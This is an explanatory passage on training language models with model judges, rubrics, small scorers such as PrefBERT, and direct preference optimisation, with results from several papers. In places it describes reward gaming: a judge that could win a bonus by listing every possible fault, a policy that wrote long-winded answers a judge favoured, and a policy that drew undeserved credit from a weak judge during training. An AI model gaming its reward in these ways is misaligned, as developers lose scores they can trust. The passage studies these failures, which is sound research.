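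Model judges often gave flawed critiques even when their verdicts were right. This happened in 26% of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging. These percentages may be too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it didn't resemble the human reviewer's, and two people can have different good reasons for the same choice. In mathematics, by contrast, right answers rarely came from bad reasoning, because there are too many possible answers for guessing to work.

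#### Rewarding the reasons

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to collect written feedback from people and reward the judge for giving similar reasons:

| What the judge writes | Reward |
|---|---|
| An answer in an invalid format | −1 |
| The wrong verdict | 0 |
| The right verdict, with reasons unlike the person's | 1 |
| The right verdict, with reasons like the person's | 1 + λ |

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bonus. To measure similarity, another language model extracts the main points from both critiques and counts how many they share:

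similarity = 2 × shared points ÷ (person's points + judge's points)

The judge gets the bonus if the similarity is above 0.5. Suppose the person makes two points and the judge makes three. If they share one, the similarity is 2/5 = 0.4 and there is no bonus. If they share two, it is 4/5 = 0.8. If the denominator left out the judge's points, the judge could earn the bonus by listing every possible fault.

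The researchers tested this measure on a small sample of 49 critiques that they had labelled themselves. GPT-5-mini correctly separated sound critiques from flawed ones 86% of the time when it could compare them with a person's critique, but only 49% of the time without one. Judges trained with the bonus also chose the right output more often than judges trained on verdicts alone.

Written critiques cost more to collect than preference labels, so Wang and colleagues used the examples that had human critiques to train another model to predict the reward. They then used this model on pairs that had only a preference label, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. According to the paper, this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. It reduces the amount of human writing needed, but the added model could learn to reward reasons that merely sound like a person's.

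#### How well judges agree with people

Model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, at least on some tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of three model judges with human graders of medical and science answers. The models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. This is within the range earlier studies found between human graders.

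A rubric can also make a judge more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved and edited copies to make them worse. When shown both versions, judges of every size picked the approved answer more often if they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. However, these planted faults may be easier to find than the faults that training produces.

Model judges have biases of their own. A judge that compares two outputs may favour the one it reads first, so developers often run the comparison again with the order reversed. If the verdict changes, they can count the pair as a tie or discard it. Reversing the order doesn't correct a preference for longer outputs, because the judge would favour the same output in either order.

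### Scorers for long answers

A large judge is slow and expensive when training needs millions of scores. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built PrefBERT, a much smaller scorer with 150 million parameters. It reads a reference answer and the policy's output together and predicts the output's quality.

Its 19,000 training examples each have a reference answer, another answer, and a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers convert a rating to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. PrefBERT then computes

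r_θ = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the network's representation of the two texts, w and b are learned weights, and σ is the logistic function. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and the converted rating. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this gives the scores a fixed level as well as fixed gaps.

Li and colleagues used PrefBERT and three other rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on questions and instructions with long answers. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5:

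| Reward used in training | Average rating | Answers rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.59 | 53% |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 3.37 | 41% |
| BERTScore (similarity of word representations) | 3.49 | 48% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 71% |
| Ordinary reward model, 3 billion parameters | 3.99 | 72% |

Training on either of the older similarity measures made the answers worse than no training at all. PrefBERT did as well as a reward model 20 times larger, and human experts also preferred answers from the policy trained with PrefBERT to answers from policies trained on the older measures. The larger model's result may be inflated, because its policy wrote long-winded answers and GPT-4 tends to favour longer ones.

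PrefBERT needs a reference answer for every training prompt. In this experiment, some references came from Reddit posts and others from an older OpenAI model, so they weren't necessarily good. A policy trained this way may also lose reward for a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference, which is a particular problem for stories and advice.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGenAlign*, took a different approach and used a large judge to label comparisons for an ordinary reward model. Their prompts asked for answers based on web pages, descriptions of restaurants based on structured data, and summaries of news articles. For each prompt, they took answers from two of 12 language models. OpenAI's o3 then compared the answers on four criteria:

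- whether they invented information;
- whether they covered everything relevant;
- whether they were concise;
- for web questions, whether they cited their sources.

Zhang and colleagues had o3 judge each pair three times, with instructions to give most weight to invention and coverage. They used the majority verdict as the label, which produced 33,000 training pairs.

Three annotators with journalism degrees judged 300 pairs to check the labels. Their majority choice matched o3's label 81% of the time, ranging from 77% for web questions to 83% for restaurants. That is higher than the 72% to 77% agreement typical between two human raters, but taking a majority vote and comparing answers from different models both make agreement easier.

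The reward model that they trained on these labels picked the same answer as o3 on 85.9% of new pairs. Existing reward models managed between 73% and 78%, even though most scored above 90% on RewardBench. This shows that general reward models may do poorly on long answers, but part of the new model's advantage comes from having learned from the judge that set the test. If its disagreements with o3 are unrelated to o3's disagreements with people, it would match the annotators' majority about 72% of the time:

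0.81 × 0.859 + 0.19 × 0.141 ≈ 0.72

The real figure could be higher or lower, since nobody compared the reward model with the annotators directly. Its accuracy on o3's labels doesn't measure its agreement with the annotators.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes straight from comparisons to a trained policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

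π*(s|p) = π_ref(s|p) · exp(r(s; p)/β) ÷ Z(p)

Normally a developer learns the reward r and then looks for the policy π*. But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(s; p) = β ln[π*(s|p) ÷ π_ref(s|p)] + β ln Z(p)

An output therefore has a high reward if the best policy makes it much more likely than the reference policy does. The awkward part is Z(p), a sum over every possible output, which nobody can calculate. Fortunately, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β ln Z(p) is the same in both. It cancels, leaving

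P(s1 preferred to s2) = σ(β ln[π*(s1|p)/π_ref(s1|p)] − β ln[π*(s2|p)/π_ref(s2|p)])

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, π, and adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is

−ln σ(β ln[π(preferred|p)/π_ref(preferred|p)] − β ln[π(rejected|p)/π_ref(rejected|p)])

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with β ln(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Training needs only four probabilities for each comparison, two from each policy, and doesn't require generating text or running a separate reward model.

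Suppose that β is 0.1 and raters prefer one kind of summary to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.99. The policy must then change the relative odds of the two summaries by a factor of exp(9.9), or about 20,000. Because a summary has many tokens, the change to each token can be much smaller. If the policy changed only the probability of the preferred summary, and that summary had 40 tokens, it would need to make each token about 28% more likely.

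As in reward-model training, pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions.

#### The assumption that remains

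DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the assumption that one score for each output explains raters' choices. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any reward compatible with the Bradley–Terry model can be written in DPO's form, up to a constant for each prompt. The policy therefore learns the same compromise between raters that a reward model would.

In the earlier example of raters split 55 to 45, the fitted score put B ahead of A by 0.53. At β = 0.1, DPO's target policy would make B about 200 times more likely relative to A than it was before training, even though most raters prefer A. DPO can't represent cyclic preferences either.

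Standard DPO also learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, so nothing in its loss directly discourages a new fault that appears in none of them. A separate reward model can score new outputs that the policy produces during training, although its scores may be wrong. Raheja and Pochhi describe a proof that methods like DPO need comparisons covering everything a policy might produce, whereas reinforcement learning needs them to cover only what the best policy would produce. They also note that DPO's built-in KL limit holds at the ideal solution but doesn't constrain the policy before training reaches it.

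A developer can reduce the problem by alternating between training with DPO and collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, but people or model judges then have to label a new batch every round.

### What companies have disclosed

Three research papers from 2026 show what some companies are testing for open-ended prompts. Wang and colleagues are on Alibaba's Qwen-Character team, Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, and the ProRubric work involved an internship at ByteDance. The papers describe experiments, not how a company trained a product.

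Claims about general practice are less specific. Wang and colleagues call reinforcement learning on preference labels the mainstream way to train judges that write out their reasons. Zhang and colleagues describe learned reward models as standard for model families including GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen. Neither claim shows how much of the reward used to train a current product on poems or advice comes from human comparisons, rubrics or model judges. Lambert observes that the balance between human and AI comparisons is not public, and the same is true of this broader mix.

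### Whether people still have to judge

Model judges can replace most of the human labour of comparing outputs. Zhang and colleagues used 900 human judgements, three for each of 300 pairs, to check a method that labelled 33,000 training pairs. Having people label the training pairs would have taken more than 36 times as many judgements, even with one rater per pair.

Someone still had to decide that inventing facts was worse than being wordy, and write this into o3's instructions. Raters who compare outputs make such decisions case by case, often without noticing. With a rubric or a judge, a few people make them once for thousands of prompts. Their decisions are easier for outsiders to inspect if the developer publishes the criteria, but a mistake can affect all of those prompts.

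The check against people also has limits. With 300 pairs, an agreement rate of 81% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. More importantly, the check covers only outputs from before training. Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge gave undeserved credit more and more often as the policy learned from it, so a judge that passes at the start may fail later. People would have to check it again on the trained policy's outputs, for the same reason that developers collect fresh comparisons.

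Adding more model judges can't always settle whether training improved the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test in which two judges, without seeing a rubric, compared science answers from before and after rubric training. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1%. Finding out which judge was right would take a person who knows the science and has time to read the answers.
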